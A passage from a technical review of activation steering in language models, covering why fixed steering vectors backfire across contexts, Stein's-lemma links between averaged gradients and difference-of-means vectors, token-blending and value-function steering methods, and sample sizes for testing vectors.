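The first unit of positive steering raises topic focus by 0.02 and the second by 0.09. Sentiment also rises more with the second unit than the first, but under negative steering the two units change it by nearly equal amounts. Language becomes simpler at strength 1 and then partly reverts at strength 2, while the spread between summaries doubles. A slope measured at zero steering strength would not have predicted any of these differences.

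At strength 5, topic focus falls again because the text breaks down. Braun and colleagues describe two stages of damage once the strength goes beyond about 2 in either direction. At first the output includes made-up facts that fit the steering, such as cheerful events that don't appear in the article. With stronger steering, it repeats words associated with the target. Sentiment vectors led to more made-up facts than vectors for simpler language, and larger models could be steered more strongly before their output degraded.

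The first stage is easy to miss if you measure only the intended behaviour. A summary with an invented happy ending gets a higher sentiment score than an accurate one, so the score can keep rising while the summary gets worse. On Llama 3 8B, overlap with human-written reference summaries stayed level for sentiment steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and declined steadily outside that range.

We can measure this damage by the KL divergence between the model's steered and unsteered predictions. As with patching, this divergence has zero slope at zero strength and at first grows with the square of the strength. A search that follows only the gradient of the behaviour can therefore continue until the text deteriorates, which is another reason to limit the vector's length.

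Part of the trouble may come from applying the same push at every token. Braun and colleagues tried skipping the push at any token where the activation had already moved further towards the target than the average positive example. On Gemma 3 4B this reduced the damage but also weakened the steering. They suspect that earlier steered tokens had often already shifted the context far enough, so another full push took the activations outside their usual range.

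## Whether a direction found in one context works in another

Researchers usually compute a steering direction on one set of prompts and use it on others. Even when a push is small enough for the gradient to predict its effect, that prediction holds only for the prompt used to compute the gradient.

### How the prompt changes the gradient

The next-token gradient depends on the unembedding rows, the token probabilities and the Jacobian *J*. The unembedding rows are the same on every prompt, but the other two change. *J* changes because attention reads from different positions on different prompts, and the normalisation and feed-forward layers respond more or less strongly to the same change in their input.

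In the toy model, the logit *g* = *xy* has the gradient (*y*, *x*). At the activation (1, 2), the gradient is (2, 1). At (−1, −2), where *g* is also 2, it is (−2, −1), the opposite direction. Adding (0.2, 0.1) raises *g* to 2.52 in the first context and lowers it to 1.52 in the second. The average of the two gradients is (0, 0), so someone who averaged over both contexts would find no direction, even though each context has a direction that raises *g*.

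Cancellation can also be useful. Suppose *x* favours the answer letter A over B, while *y* favours corrigible answers. The gradient of the corrigible answer's lead might be (3, 1) when that answer is A and (−3, 1) when it is B. Adding (3, 1) on a question where the corrigible answer is B changes the lead by −9 + 1 = −8, so a vector taken from one question would lower the lead on half of the others. The average of the two gradients, (0, 1), has no letter component and raises the lead by 1 on both kinds of question.

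### How often a vector backfires

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how often adding a difference-of-means vector makes the intended answer less likely, which they call anti-steering. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about AI behaviour and personality. For each question, they fitted a line to the logit difference between the two answers across these strengths, and counted a negative slope as anti-steering. In several datasets, anti-steering occurred on almost half of the questions.

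Answer letters explained much of the variation in some datasets. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data, so a constant preference for A should have cancelled out, as in the example above. But the corrigibility vector still worked better on questions where B was the intended answer, and a vector for self-awareness worked better where A was. Balancing can't remove this kind of interaction, where the letter changes how well the vector works.

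Changing the training prompts doesn't help much either. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built difference-of-means vectors from seven types of prompt. Every type worked on average, but all often had the opposite of the intended effect, and none clearly beat the others. A thesis by the same first author, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the rates for 36 datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering at strength 1 moved about a third of test answers the wrong way, with rates between 3% and 50% for individual datasets. The overall rate stayed between 29% and 43% across prompt types, including those that added instructions or worked examples of the behaviour. Vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosine similarities as low as 0.07.

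The thesis also describes two early signs of unreliability. One is disagreement among the individual activation differences used to build the steering vector. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the average of all the differences, and in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. If all the differences have the same length, the average cosine between a difference and the steering vector is one divided by this ratio, so about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable. For the two gradients in the answer-letter example, the ratio is 3.2. The other sign is that activations with and without the behaviour overlap along the steering vector, in which case shifting them all by the same amount doesn't reliably turn one kind into the other.

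These are correlations across datasets, and low agreement doesn't prove that the behaviour has opposed directions. Each difference also contains details specific to its question. The pushes were full-length, so curvature could explain some of the backfiring.

### Moving vectors to new prompts, tasks and models

A vector that works near the activations it came from is only weak evidence that one direction works everywhere. Tan and colleagues point out that applying it to different prompts is a stricter test. They did this with the same difference-of-means vectors by adding an instruction to show more or less of the behaviour, either in the system message or before the question. Steering mostly still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well before, with rank correlations of 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen, but the effects were weaker on average. Transfer was somewhat better when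 the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem because people mostly want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do.

Steering can lose more of its effect when the task changes. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made 36 difference-of-means vectors for writing styles such as rhyme, sarcasm or all-caps emphasis. They tuned each vector's layer and strength on short general questions, like how to improve at public speaking, then used the vectors to steer Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B as they wrote summaries and emails from source documents. Many styles became weaker, and this happened to more styles in summaries than in emails. Headers and second-person narration transferred poorly on both models, while the style of a tweet became stronger.

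The size of these changes is uncertain, because one judge model rated the short answers from 0 to 100 and a different one rated the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. Some styles were already hard to steer on the original questions. Formal tone and bullet points, which affect a whole text, were among the easiest to steer in both models. Rhyme was among the hardest, perhaps because it matters mainly at the ends of lines, while the vector acts on every token.

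Adding a second vector also changes the context in which the first one acts. When Subbiah and colleagues combined two styles on the original questions, the average rating fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and how they combined the styles.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested whether steering methods work on new models, using up to 36 models from 14 families. They used two kinds of vector. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving antonyms. A task vector is a single activation copied from such a prompt into one without examples. Neither is computed from gradients or mean differences. A vector succeeded if the model reached at least 90% of the accuracy it achieves with five examples in its prompt. With the usual settings, function vectors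 succeeded in 20% of model-task combinations, and a wider search over strengths and numbers of heads raised this to 52%. Task vectors succeeded in 35%.

Da Silva and colleagues rebuilt every vector for every model, so they tested whether the method of building a vector transfers between models rather than whether the vector itself does. Their results look less encouraging than those of Tan and colleagues, who found that largely the same datasets were steerable on both models they tested (a rank correlation of 0.77). But two models are too few to establish how far that agreement extends.

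### How much of the failure is special to gradients

None of the failures described so far involved a gradient. Any method that adds the same vector in every context will backfire if the right direction differs between contexts, no matter how the researcher found the vector.

Li, Li and Huang (2026), in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, compared difference-of-means vectors with BiPO, the preference-trained vectors of Cao and colleagues, on seven behaviours. BiPO increased the intended answer's lead on 63% of questions with Llama 2 7B Chat and 61% with Qwen3 14B, compared with 54% and 51% for difference of means. The BiPO vectors, which are fitted by gradient descent, were somewhat more reliable but still failed on more than a third of the questions.

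Some of the individual rates suggest that some vectors simply make the same word more likely every time. For narcissism on Llama, where every question has the answers Yes and No, both methods succeeded on almost exactly half of the questions. We would expect that from such a vector if each word is the intended answer equally often.

Gradient fitting does seem to have its own weakness, because the optimiser can exploit any shortcut in the training text. Li and colleagues trained BiPO vectors on questions about hallucination, many of which contain a false premise. On those questions, the vectors moved the hallucination rating, which runs from 1 to 4, from 2.50 up to 3.40 or down to 1.54. The researchers then had a model rewrite the questions with true premises, and the rating without steering was 1.50. Steering towards hallucination raised it to 1.72, but steering away from hallucination also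 raised it, to 1.90. The vector had apparently made the model contradict a question's premise whether or not it was true. When asked about the pituitary gland's nickname, the "master gland", the model called it a misconception. The difference-of-means vector hardly changed the ratings on either set, so it had no effect on the original questions that could fail to carry over.

Fitted vectors can also affect answers to unrelated questions. With the wealth-seeking BiPO vector at its usual strength, 24% of answers to ordinary factual questions included irrelevant talk of wealth. At 1.5 times that strength, 82% did. For example, an answer about the number of *Dragon Ball Z* episodes included a promise that the model would maximise its returns.

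A raw gradient from one prompt is also at a disadvantage because it contains everything peculiar to that prompt, whereas a difference of means averages over hundreds of prompts. Still, some one-example vectors and singular vectors did work on new prompts.

### Averaging gradients over contexts

The obvious remedy is to compute the gradient in many contexts and average, as the Jacobian lens does. A result from statistics, Stein's lemma, connects this average to differences of means. Let *f*(*h*) be any smooth output that depends on the activation *h*, and suppose that across contexts *h* follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with covariance matrix *S*. Then

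(10)  average of ∇*f*(*h*) = *S*⁻¹ Cov(*h*, *f*(*h*))

where Cov(*h*, *f*(*h*)) lists the covariance of each entry of *h* with the output. The right-hand side needs no backpropagation, only recorded activations and outputs. It also equals the coefficients of the best straight-line fit of *f* to *h*.

The proof is short if *h* is a single number *x* with mean *m* and variance *s*². A Gaussian density *p* has the slope *p*′(*x*) = −(*x* − *m*) *p*(*x*)/*s*². Integration by parts then turns the average slope of *f* into a covariance:

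∫ *f*′*p* = −∫ *f* *p*′ = (1/*s*²) ∫ (*x* − *m*) *f* *p* = Cov(*x*, *f*)/*s*²

To get to differences of means, let *f*(*h*) be the probability that the model shows a behaviour when its activation is *h*. If a share *q* of the contexts show the behaviour, the covariance of the activation with the yes-or-no outcome is *q*(1 − *q*) times the difference between the two group means, μ⁺ and μ⁻. So

(11)  average of ∇*f*(*h*) = *q*(1 − *q*) *S*⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

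Under these assumptions, the averaged gradient is a difference-of-means vector multiplied by the inverse covariance *S*⁻¹, a correction known as whitening. The correction matters when activations contain features that accompany the behaviour without causing it. Suppose the output is 3*y*, and *x* and *y* each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The covariance of (*x*, *y*) with the output is (2.4, 3), even though *x* has no effect on the output. Multiplying by *S*⁻¹ gives (0, 3), the true gradient.

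Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two groups, gives the same direction as formula (11). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* computes this direction for all 36 datasets and finds that it separates the two groups even for behaviours that steer badly, where they overlap along the plain difference of means. But the thesis tests each direction on the same 1,000 activations used to fit it. With 4,096 numbers per activation, some direction will perfectly separate almost any two groups of that size. The covariance matrix of so few activations has no inverse, so anyone using formula (11) needs far more data or a simplifying assumption about *S*.

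The Gaussian assumption also fails, most clearly for the behaviours that steer best, because their activations form two separate clusters. Suppose half of the activations are very close to −1, where the behaviour never occurs, and half are very close to +1, where it always does, with the probability jumping somewhere in between. The gradient is almost zero at every activation that occurs, so its average is too. But the covariance divided by the variance is 0.5, the slope of a straight line from one cluster to the other. Here the mean difference describes the effect of a long push much better than the averaged gradient does.

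Formula (11) also applies only when the model itself produces the outcome from *h*. In the usual training pairs, the experimenter appends the answer letter, so the label describes the text the model has read rather than what it will do next. If activations at other positions affect the output and vary together with *h*, the formula also counts their effect as an effect of *h*, which a real gradient would not.

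Even where the lemma holds exactly, the average gradient may be useless. If *x* and *y* are independent with mean zero, the average gradient of *xy* is (0, 0), and so is the covariance of (*x*, *y*) with *xy*, although in almost every context some push would raise *xy*.

### Averaged connections between features

Averages over contexts can still help in choosing among candidate directions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an experiment with learned features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. Two of them respond to the colour green and promote words related to it. When the model has to name the colour of grass, suppressing one changes the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other does nothing.

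To tell such features apart, the team listed the later features each one connects to. They weighted each connection by how the two features are active together in ordinary text, so that connections the model rarely uses count for less. The ineffective feature fed mostly into features for writing colours as numeric codes. When the question asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature did change the answer, to the code for blue.

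They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and had it rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer to a given prompt. Only one feature in each group did. On a scale where 0 means the right feature always came first and 0.5 is chance, the model scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when the averaged connections were added. The improvement is modest, ten groups is a small test, and the team calls such results preliminary. The improvement may be small partly because the feature that matters depends on the question, as in the green example, and an average over contexts doesn't include the question.

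### Recomputing the direction at every token

The alternative to averaging is to compute a new direction for each activation. Li and colleagues first tried this without a gradient, by pushing each activation towards the centre of the 64 most similar ones recorded from answers that showed the behaviour. With pushes of the same length, this raised accuracy more than a difference-of-means vector did for corrigibility and for willingness to coordinate with other AIs, but neither method worked for narcissism.

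Steering Vector Fields trains a small neural network to distinguish activations at the end of answers that show the behaviour from those at the end of answers that don't. The network outputs a concept score *c*(*h*) for each activation *h*, and the steering direction at *h* is the gradient ∇*c*(*h*). This is the gradient of the small network's output, not the language model's, so computing it requires no backpropagation through the language model.

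With a linear score, the gradient would be nearly the same everywhere and the method would amount to an ordinary steering vector. In a test with three behaviours, replacing the curved score with a linear one cut accuracy from 88.5% to 51.0%. But difference-of-means vectors, which are also fixed directions, averaged 65% on the same behaviours, so something besides the fixed direction must have lowered the linear version's accuracy.

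The full method uses one score for ten layers. It compresses each activation to 64 numbers, adjusts for differences between layers, and then steers at four of the layers together. Averaged over the seven behaviours, the results for Llama 2 7B Chat separate the benefit of recomputing the direction from that of coordinating the layers:

| Method | Accuracy | Questions moved the right way |
|---|---|---|
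| No steering | 52.0% | – |
| Difference of means, one layer | 61.9% | 53.5% |
| Difference of means, several layers | 64.3% | 54.4% |
| BiPO, one layer | 59.9% | 62.9% |
| Recomputed gradient, one layer | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| Recomputed gradient, several layers, separate scores | 71.6% | 64.4% |
| Recomputed gradient, several layers, shared score | 87.2% | 82.2% |

At a single layer, recomputing the gradient moved no more questions the right way than BiPO's fixed vector did. Most of the improvement appeared only when the layers shared a score. So either context dependence explains less of the failure than the main comparison suggests, or a single layer doesn't contain enough information to find the right direction.

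In an experiment by Li and colleagues, a steering direction lost much of its effect within a few tokens as the model generated text. They applied a push at every token of replies of up to 128 tokens but varied how often they recomputed the direction. GPT-4.1 rated the replies from 1 to 4 for four behaviours, and the average without steering was 2.01. Recomputing at every token raised the average to 2.64, at every second token to 2.49 and at every fourth to 2.30.

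Yet the method's large advantage over fixed vectors on multiple-choice questions almost disappeared against BiPO in free text. Across all the behaviours rated on Llama, the method scored 2.86, BiPO 2.82 and difference of means 2.23. On Qwen3 14B, the gap to BiPO was 0.01. The better argument for recomputing the direction is that steering had fewer unintended effects. None of the answers to factual questions mentioned wealth or power needlessly, and on the hallucination questions with corrected premises, steering could raise the rating from 1.50 to 2.26 or lower it to 1.34, as intended.

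Concept scores are also easy to combine. Li and colleagues steer towards two behaviours by taking the gradient of a smoothed minimum of their scores, which gives more weight to the behaviour with the lower score. This method averaged 75.8% accuracy when combining wealth-seeking with interest in science, compared with about 52% for difference of means and BiPO. But a simpler trained method, which rescales and shifts the activations at every layer, reached 75.2%.

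Computing the gradient takes little computation. The main step needs about 260,000 multiplications per layer, compared with roughly 200 million for a token to pass through one layer of the Llama model. The method repeats this step at every token, so generation is slower than with a fixed vector, though Li and colleagues report times in a similar range to those of the other trained methods. The method also needs labelled pairs of answers for each behaviour, a search for the right layers and strength, and access to the activations throughout generation.

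The score only measures how much an activation resembles those at the end of answers that show the behaviour. Following its gradient halfway through a reply increases that resemblance, but may not make the model more likely to finish the reply in the intended way.

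## Estimating effects that pass through sampled text

A push partway through a reply can change the ending by changing the next few words. Ordinary backpropagation misses this effect because it cannot pass through the random choice of a token. Other methods can estimate it, but they either introduce their own errors or need a great many sampled texts.

### Where backpropagation stops

In the earlier two-token example, the model writes A with probability 0.5 + 0.1*v* and otherwise writes B. The answer is right 30% of the time after A and 60% of the time after B. To choose the first token, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes A if the number is below 0.5 + 0.1*v*.

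Suppose the draw is 0.3. The model writes A at *v* = 0, and it still writes A if we nudge *v* up or down, so the derivative of the token with respect to *v* is zero. The same holds for almost every other draw. But when *v* rises from 0 to 0.1, draws between 0.50 and 0.51 switch from B to A. These make up 1% of all draws, and each switch lowers the chance of a right answer by 30 percentage points, so B(*v*) falls by 0.003, which gives the slope of −0.03 that we found before. Backpropagation through each sampled text gives zero, so the average is still zero however many texts we sample.

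Small pushes to a real model also leave most outcomes unchanged. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. In one experiment, Kirin repeatedly copied the model's state partway through this computation and perturbed each copy slightly. Of 3,406 perturbed copies, 92.8% ended with the same score as the copy they came from, 3.9% did better and 3.3% did worse.

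When a token does change, the effect can last for the rest of the text. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered two Gemma 2 models with a feature related to reasoning. The steering strength started in the hundreds and fell to about 1 within eight or nine tokens, yet the models went on to solve maths problems step by step. Steering at constant strength often made them repeat a single word, such as "Since". Xie compares steering that fades this way to adding a guiding word to the prompt.

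A vector can affect more than a reply's opening, though. In another of Xie's tests, a difference-of-means vector made every reply begin with "fastjson" and produced the required JSON format 97.6% of the time. Adding "fastjson" to the prompt without the vector worked less well.

### Replacing the token with an average

One way round the break is to feed the model a blend of all possible next tokens instead of a single one. The blend changes smoothly with the probabilities, so backpropagation can pass through it. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, used this idea to steer the sentiment of text from a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters. Their method repeats these steps for each token:

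1. Run the model on the text so far to get the next-token probabilities.
2. Average the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by these probabilities, and feed the result to the model as if it were the next token.
3. Score the sentiment with a small classifier that reads the average of the model's output vectors.
4. Backpropagate the score to the keys and values stored for earlier tokens, which attention reads, and shift them along the gradient. Repeat this three to ten times.
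5. Sample a real token from the shifted model and add it to the text.

Dathathri and colleagues note that the blend gives a biased estimate. They considered the score-function gradient but expected it to converge more slowly.

The tea example shows how large the bias can be. The embedding of "milk" was (3, 2) and that of "rain" was (−3, 3), so the objective *f* = *x*² + 3*y* is 15 for "milk" and 18 for "rain". If the model writes "rain" with probability 0.2 and "milk" otherwise, making "rain" more likely raises the average of *f* at a rate of 3. But at the blended embedding, (1.8, 2.2), *f* is only 9.84, and moving the blend towards "rain" changes *f* at a rate of −18.6, which has the wrong sign because the blend is unlike either word.

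Dathathri and colleagues also steered towards seven topics. For these they maximised the total probability of a list of words at the next position, which doesn't require blending. Human judges rated the results, both for single texts and for the best of several texts as ranked by the method's own score:

| Method | On the intended topic | Intended sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| No steering, one text | 11.1% | 19.3% |
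| No steering, best of several | 15.8% | 41.5% |
| Gradient steering, one text | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| Gradient steering, best of several | 51.7% | 73.7% |

Of the two tasks, only sentiment used the blend. On that task, following the gradient was about as effective as generating several unsteered texts and keeping the best, and combining these methods worked much better than either alone. Steering also made the text less fluent, lowering the average rating for single texts from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5, even though the method penalises KL divergence and mixes the steered predictions with the unsteered ones. Dathathri and colleagues found both measures necessary to avoid text that satisfies the classifier but looks unrealistic.

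The method evaluates only one token beyond the current text. If sentiment depends on a choice ten tokens later, the classifier can detect this only to the extent that the model's output vectors already indicate it.

### Looking several tokens ahead

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) extends the blend over several tokens. Its method, LA-HDMI, starts from a text and a user's edits to some of its words. At each step, it finds the edited positions within a fixed distance ahead and sums the new word's logit minus the old word's logit over those positions. It then moves the current activation along the gradient of this sum before choosing the next token.

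The difference between two logits matters here for the same reason as the subtraction in formula (1). In a test with single verbs, Khorasani and colleagues tried to switch a sentence's subject between singular and plural. When they raised only the new verb's logit, the switch scored 0.74 out of 1 for how completely it succeeded, compared with 0.94 when they also lowered the old verb's logit.

Language models aren't trained on blended tokens, and Khorasani and colleagues found that feeding several in a row back into the model quickly ruins the text, even without steering. They therefore use a lower temperature for the blends that generate text than for the blends that compute gradients. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before softmax. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the first gets a probability of 0.73 at a temperature of 1 and 0.99995 at a temperature of 0.1. At the low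 temperature, the blend is almost exactly the embedding of a real token, so the model can generate text normally.

The low temperature can't also be used to compute the gradient, because a nearly real token blocks the gradient almost as completely as a real one. In this example, the first token's probability changes with its logit at a rate of 0.197 at temperature 1 but only 0.0005 at temperature 0.1. LA-HDMI therefore generates text at low temperature but computes the gradient at a temperature near 1, so the gradient doesn't quite correspond to the text the model generates.

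In one example, the user changed "was" to "were" in "Today, he was upset and left the room". The steered model wrote "we were", so the gradient had changed a word before the edit. In a longer sentence, the user changed "his" to "her" in "the boy with the red shirt took his own bag". The model wrote "her own bag" and began the next sentence with "She", but left "the boy" unchanged. Khorasani and colleagues explain that the gradient can vanish before it reaches a word several positions back.

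The only evidence for this lookahead is examples like these. The paper's scores come from the version that changes a single next token. Its argument that they carry over to whole sequences is weak, because fading occurs only over longer stretches of text, which single-token scores don't cover. The objective also rewards particular words at particular positions, so extending it to a behaviour such as flattery would require a differentiable score for the whole text.

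### When an exact gradient is too noisy to use

Lookahead gradients fade because each step multiplies them by another Jacobian. After 300 steps, a small change that shrinks by 5% per step falls to about two ten-millionths of its original size, while one that grows by 5% per step becomes more than two million times larger. With a fixed text, a path from an activation to a later prediction crosses each of the Llama model's 32 layers at most once. With blended tokens, the path starts again from the first layer at every token, so it can cross 9,600 layers over 300 tokens.

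*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) studies systems in which tiny changes grow into very different outcomes, as is typical of chaotic systems. One example is a simulated walking robot controlled by a small neural network. With all randomness held fixed, the robot's loss varied smoothly with the network's weights when the simulation ran for a few time steps, but became highly sensitive to them when it ran for more. Averaging the loss over the random draws made it smooth again, but the variance of the gradient, computed by exact differentiation through the simulation, still grew exponentially with the number of steps.

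Metz and colleagues illustrate this with a wavy curve, of which we can take the version

0.1 sin(1000*x*) + (*x*/10)² + 0.1

near *x* = 5. The waves move the curve up and down by only 0.1, but their slope swings between −100 and 100. If we blur the curve by averaging over random shifts in *x* with a standard deviation of 0.3, the waves vanish and the slope is simply 0.1. Averaging exact slopes at randomly shifted points does give 0.1 eventually, but bringing the typical error down to 0.05 takes about two million of them.

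An estimate that uses only the height of the curve needs about 600 points for the same accuracy. It weights each random shift by the height at the shifted point, much as the score-function gradient weights a text's log-probability gradient by the text's score. The height stays between about 0.1 and 0.7 for nearly all shifts, however steep the waves are, so the noise doesn't grow with their slope. But such estimates get worse as the number of quantities to adjust grows, as Metz and colleagues also point out.

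These examples come from robots, learned optimisers and simulated materials, so they don't show that blended text behaves chaotically. *PIPPS* (2019) hypothesises that backpropagation through very deep or recurrent networks could degenerate into a random walk for the same reason. Khorasani and colleagues instead observed fading in language models. Either way, the score-function gradient avoids the long product of Jacobians, and its noise grows much more slowly with length.

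### Following a prediction of the final score

A value function, mentioned earlier as a possible baseline, can account for later tokens without differentiating through them. Here it is a small network that predicts the final score from the model's current activation. Because it is trained on texts the model sampled, its predictions already include the usual consequences of later choices.

Kong and colleagues introduced this form of steering in 2024 under the name RE-Control. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, describe its training. A reward model, which is a separate network trained to rate replies, scores each finished text. The value function V then minimises

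(12)  average over *t* of [ V(*h*ₜ) − targetₜ ]²

where the target is the finished text's reward at the last token and V(*h*ₜ₊₁) at every earlier one. Training treats the target as a fixed number at each update. In the two-token example, V learns to predict 0.3 after A and 0.6 after B. Before the first token, its targets are 0.3 and 0.6 equally often, so it learns 0.45, which includes the effect of choosing an opening.

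Before sampling each token, RE-Control takes many small steps from the current activation along the gradient of V. The gradient passes only through V's three layers, so each step needs little computation. V resembles the concept score in Steering Vector Fields, but it learns to predict how replies tend to end rather than to recognize what an ending looks like.

However, V learns from correlations, so its gradient can be wrong even if all its predictions are right. Suppose two features *x* and *y* are always equal in ordinary text, and the reward is 3*y*. A value function that predicts 3*x* makes no errors on such text. Moving 2 units along its gradient increases *x* but not *y*, so the predicted reward rises by 6 while the true reward stays the same. V is also trained on unsteered continuations, so its predictions become less reliable as steering takes the model further from the text it usually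 writes.

Ashrafi and colleagues add two terms to the loss. The first, −log σ(V(preferred) − V(rejected)), compares the final activations of two replies to the same prompt and trains V to be higher for the reply that people preferred. The second is the squared difference between V at the end of the model's own reply and V at the end of the preferred reply, which keeps V from drifting towards extreme values. Their best settings take 100 steps per token.

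The tests of RE-Control and Pref-CTRL used two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of human preferences, with 1,000 prompts from each set. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, RE-Control's replies beat the human-preferred reply in 53.5% to 73.3% of cases, and Pref-CTRL's did so 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points more often. With two other judge models, Pref-CTRL's advantage was 0.2 to 6.7 points, and the largest gap was 73.5% against 66.8%. On two datasets not used to train the value function, the advantage was about two points. The main results don't include the unsteered models, so they don't show how much of the success came from steering. For one model and dataset, choosing the best of several sampled replies won 72.1% of the time with GPT-5.1 as the judge, close to Pref-CTRL's 73.6%.

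In one result, steering seems to have exploited the predictor. When Ashrafi and colleagues added only the preference term, the average reward for Vicuna 7B on one dataset rose from −5.41 to −5.36, but all three judges preferred its replies less often. With both terms, the average reward and all three judges' win rates rose. Taking more or longer steps than in the best setting lowered the average reward, although each step is meant to increase the predicted reward.

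### Training a vector on sampled outcomes

The score-function gradient requires a lot of sampled text, although it doesn't need blended tokens or a value function. At each training step, Sinii and colleagues had the model write 16 solutions to each of 128 maths problems, checked the answers with a program, and updated the vector once. For Qwen2.5-Math 7B, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per solution, one step can use up to about 8 million tokens.

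The method subtracts each problem's average score as a baseline, so a problem contributes nothing if all 16 solutions are right or all are wrong. When the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 44% of cases. For a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 texts, 98% of groups of 16 contain no example and so give no signal. The method is therefore best at strengthening behaviours the model already shows fairly often.

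*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* reports that, for mathematical reasoning, steering vectors trained on reward are enough to match the performance of models whose weights were all trained by reinforcement learning. The paper presents this as evidence that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies skills the model already has.

These results use a vector at every layer. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector at a single layer, most layers improved results, but none matched the full set on sampled text, though several matched it under greedy decoding. They infer that training one vector can find the right mechanism but can't make the model's predictions confident enough for random sampling.

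The last-layer vector shows that the choice of tokens can have a large effect. For Qwen, it closed more than half of the gap between the original model and full training, mostly through the opening "To" described earlier. Sinii and colleagues found the same preference for "To" when they trained on a different set of problems.

Vectors at earlier layers worked differently from the last-layer vector. Sinii and colleagues measured how each vector shifted the activations after the final layer. The average shifts from any two earlier layers had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, while the last-layer vector's shift had a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 with the others. So training on outcomes doesn't produce a single "reasoning direction" that one could find at any layer.

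Reward-trained vectors also transfer unevenly between related models. Sinii and colleagues added vectors trained on the basic version of Qwen2.5 1.5B to the chat-trained version, and got 94% of the gain from that version's own vectors. But vectors from the 7B model specialised in maths made the chat-trained 7B model worse.

### Comparing texts with and without the push

The most direct way to measure the effect of a steering vector is to sample many texts with it and many without it, score them all, and compare the averages. This works at any steering strength and includes all of the vector's effects on the score, including those that pass through the sampled text. It can test a given vector but doesn't show how to find a better one.

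Suppose a behaviour occurs in 45% of unsteered texts, and we want to detect a rise to 50%. The standard formula for the number of texts needed in each condition is

(13)  *n* = 7.85 × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Here the bracket is 0.4975 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so we need about 1,560 texts per condition, or 3,120 in total. With 100 texts per condition, the chance of detecting the rise is only about 11%.

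| Rate with steering, from 45% without | Texts needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 55% | 390 |
| 50% | 1,560 |
| 47% | 9,750 |
| 46% | 38,900 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many texts, so resampling is a poor way to compute a gradient. Testing a push along each of the 4,096 entries of a Llama activation would take about 6.4 million texts even if every push changed the rate by five percentage points. Pushes small enough for a gradient change the rate far less, so they would take many more texts.

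The formula assumes that the texts are independent. Replies to the same prompt tend to be alike, so a test with few prompts can give a precise answer that doesn't hold for other prompts. For this reason, Kirin computes confidence intervals by resampling whole questions instead of individual answers.

Using the same random draws in both conditions can reduce the number of texts needed. A weak push then leaves many texts unchanged, so we only have to count the pairs whose outcomes differ. If the push turns 7.5% of texts from failures into successes and 2.5% the other way, about 310 pairs are enough to detect the same five-point rise. But the two texts can diverge after the first changed token. If their outcomes become unrelated, the number needed returns to 1,560 pairs.

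Resampling can also show which route an effect takes. In the second version of the two-token example, steering made A more likely and also raised the chance of a right answer after either opening. At *v* = 1, we can compare four conditions:

| Push while the model writes | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| Neither token | 45% |
| The first token only | 42% |
| The answer only | 50% |
| Both tokens | 47% |

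A test of both tokens together would show only the two-point gain, and would need 9,750 texts per condition to detect it. In longer texts, we could steer only the opening, or start steering only after the model has written an unsteered opening. Sinii and colleagues tested the route through the first token in this way when they added "To" to the prompt without using their vector.

### Testing fitted vectors on new text

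The maths-puzzle vectors of Nwadike and colleagues directly test fixed-text fitting. When the steered model wrote its own working, one of the better settings corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 correct answers wrong.

This test is more informative than its size suggests, because each steered text is paired with an unsteered text for the same puzzle and few outcomes differed within pairs. The net gain is 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1.4 to +2.9. The test would very probably have detected a gain of five points.

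Stronger steering didn't help. When Nwadike and colleagues applied vectors before every arithmetic step instead of only the first, more answers changed, but mainly because more answers became wrong. Using a fitted vector at its full length also made more answers wrong than it corrected. Steering did, however, change how long the working was and how often the model backtracked.

Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction to make the looped model answer correctly more often. They included the weights of a classifier that predicts success, the gradient of such a classifier's score, a difference of means, and three small trained networks, called adapters, that produce the push. None consistently improved the model's answers to new questions.

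The fixed-text failure also occurred with an adapter that Kirin trained to raise the logit of the correct answer while the model read a prepared text. The adapter raised that logit on prepared texts but had no effect when the model wrote its own text. The test covered only eight tasks.

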